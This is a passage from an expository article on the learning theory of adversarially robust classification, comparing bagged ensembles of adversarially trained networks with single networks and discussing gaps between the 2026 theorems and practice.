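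The problem still motivated theoretical work in 2026. Montasser describes the overfitting of adversarial training as severe, and Hanneke and Shaeiri describe substantial gaps between training and test robustness. The experiments they cite date from 2018 to 2020, so they don't show how large the gap is in current networks. Recent work has turned to explanations. For example, a 2025 analysis by Li and Li, cited by More and colleagues, looks at why a network can classify unaltered images well while it overfits to attacked ones.

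### Experiments with ensembles

A fair test of voting compares several small networks with one large network of the same total size. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports such a comparison under adversarial training. Adding parameters improved robustness, and an ensemble of smaller networks was more robust than a single network with the same total number of parameters.

The ensemble's advantage came from adversarially training it as if it were a single model, not from ensembling alone or from combining networks that had each been adversarially trained. That procedure is an approximate robust ERM over the class of side-by-side networks, so it is proper for that class. Bagging instead trains each voter separately and combines them only at the end. The experiment therefore favours a certain shape of large network rather than improper learning, and it does not support the specific method of the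 2026 theorems. It is also old and covered only very small ensembles.

Results for deep ensembles without an adversary suggest caution. Dern and colleagues cite several studies in which bagging harmed ensembles of large networks, although it nearly always helps with simpler models. One likely reason is that each voter is trained on less data. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, a voter in Montasser's scheme would be trained on about 20,000 different images on average, because its sample is drawn with replacement from a random prefix. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's scheme, the figure would be about 15,600. This loss doesn't invalidate the theorems, because it changes the number of examples only by a constant factor. In practice, a constant factor can determine which method performs better, especially since adversarial training benefits from more data.

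Ensembles are also difficult to evaluate. An attack on one member may leave the others unaffected, so the attacker has to target the combined prediction. This is harder when the members output only labels, because a majority vote stays constant under most small changes of the input and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. An ensemble can then appear robust only because the attack is weak. Rice and colleagues recall that stronger attacks broke many earlier defences that relied on hiding gradients in this way. A better test attacks the average of the members' scores and then checks whether the vote changes.

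*CARE* (2024) tested ensembles on security tasks such as detecting spam on Twitter, including ensembles of neural networks, decision trees and mixtures of different models. An attack that combined several methods adaptively did 15% better than one that averaged them, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time on every dataset. So voting does not by itself stop an attacker who adapts to it. These figures do not show whether a single model of the same total size would have done better or worse.

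Voting works best when the members make different mistakes, as the hypotheses of the 2019 class do. Trained networks are often less suited to it because they share mistakes. Attackers who cannot inspect a network commonly exploit this by training a substitute, finding perturbations that fool it, and using them on the real target. Bagging's guarantee implies that shared mistakes become rare among exact robust ERMs once n is much larger than d, but networks are normally far from that regime.

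Hanneke and Shaeiri leave to future work the question of whether combining adversarially trained networks in the manner of binomial bagging would improve robustness or reduce robust overfitting. A useful experiment would compare the bagged vote with at least three baselines: a single network trained on all the data, a wider network with as many weights as all the voters combined, and a vote of networks that were all trained on the full data and differ only in their random starting weights. The last comparison would separate the effect of subsampling from that of voting. It would also help to record, for each test image, the largest share of voters that any single perturbation can fool, because the proofs control this quantity.

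### Between the theorems and practice

The theorems do not imply a positive result in such an experiment, because their proofs assume that robust ERM is exact. Adversarial training only defends against the perturbations that its attack finds. A network may misclassify other perturbations of its own training images, and then the counting argument no longer works.

Another difference is that robust ERM minimizes the number of failures, whereas network training usually minimizes cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose one network fails on one of ten images, with a loss of 5 on that image and 0.1 on each of the others, for a total of 5.9. A second network fails on three of the ten, with a loss of 0.8 on each of those and 0.3 on each of the others, for a total of 4.5. The second network is better by cross-entropy, although it fails three times as often.

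Network size is a further obstacle. The VC dimension d of a network class typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. For 10 million weights and n = 50,000 images, Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound of 60d/n would be at least of order 12,000, while a robust risk can never exceed 1. The theorems therefore suggest an algorithm for networks of this size but give no numerical guarantee. The number of voters needed in the theory also grows with d*, and practical ensembles have only a handful of members.

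Finally, the theorems compare learners by how each does on its hardest distribution. On a particular kind of data, such as photographs, early stopping or a well-chosen architecture may matter more than whether the learner is proper. Hanneke and Shaeiri mention, for instance, that networks with smooth activation functions can outperform ReLU networks under adversarial training. The VC dimension alone does not explain such a difference.

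### Does any natural network class need an improper learner?

In 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether the gap between proper and improper learners exists for any interesting class of neural networks, such as the functions a specific architecture can compute, possibly with bounded weights. The 2026 theorems determine how many examples improper learners need, but they don't settle this question, because a proper learner might do as well on the classes that people use.

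Tarski's quantifier elimination theorem rules out the most extreme gap for a ReLU architecture of fixed size under the usual pixel attack. A network fails on (x, y) if some z within the allowed distance of x gets the wrong label. This condition can be written with additions, multiplications and comparisons of real numbers, plus the phrase "there exists z". The theorem removes that phrase, leaving a finite list of polynomial inequalities in the weights and x alone. A class defined by a fixed list of this kind, with a fixed number of weights, has finite VC dimension. So v is finite, and robust ERM learns the class of networks from a large enough sample.

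The bound on v from this argument can be much larger than d, so it is still open how many more examples the best proper learner needs than bagging, for which order d examples suffice. The argument also fails for networks of unlimited width with a limit on the size of their weights, because the number of weights is then not fixed.

The 2019 construction does not directly show a large gap for networks. The correct label in all its hard problems is +1, and almost any architecture can compute that constant classifier with zero weights and a bias of 1 in its last layer. A proof for networks would need problems where the architecture cannot compute the robust classifier that a vote produces.

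A proof that a class of networks can be robustly learned by a proper learner could use the projection number K, since such a learner needs only on the order of K d log K examples, up to the dependence on ε and δ. For the networks with one hidden unit on a line, K is 3. It cannot be 2, because the two networks from the earlier example and a third that always answers -1 have a majority vote that is positive only on an interval, and no network in the class can label three successive points -1, +1, -1, or the reverse. If a majority vote has either pattern, every voter disagrees with it on at least one of the three points, so at least a third of the voters disagree with it at one of them. The majority label therefore changes at most once across the points where fewer than a third disagree, and a single hidden unit can reproduce those labels. A proper learner can thus robustly learn this smallest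 class of networks, but the argument relies on the order of points on a line and does not extend directly to images.
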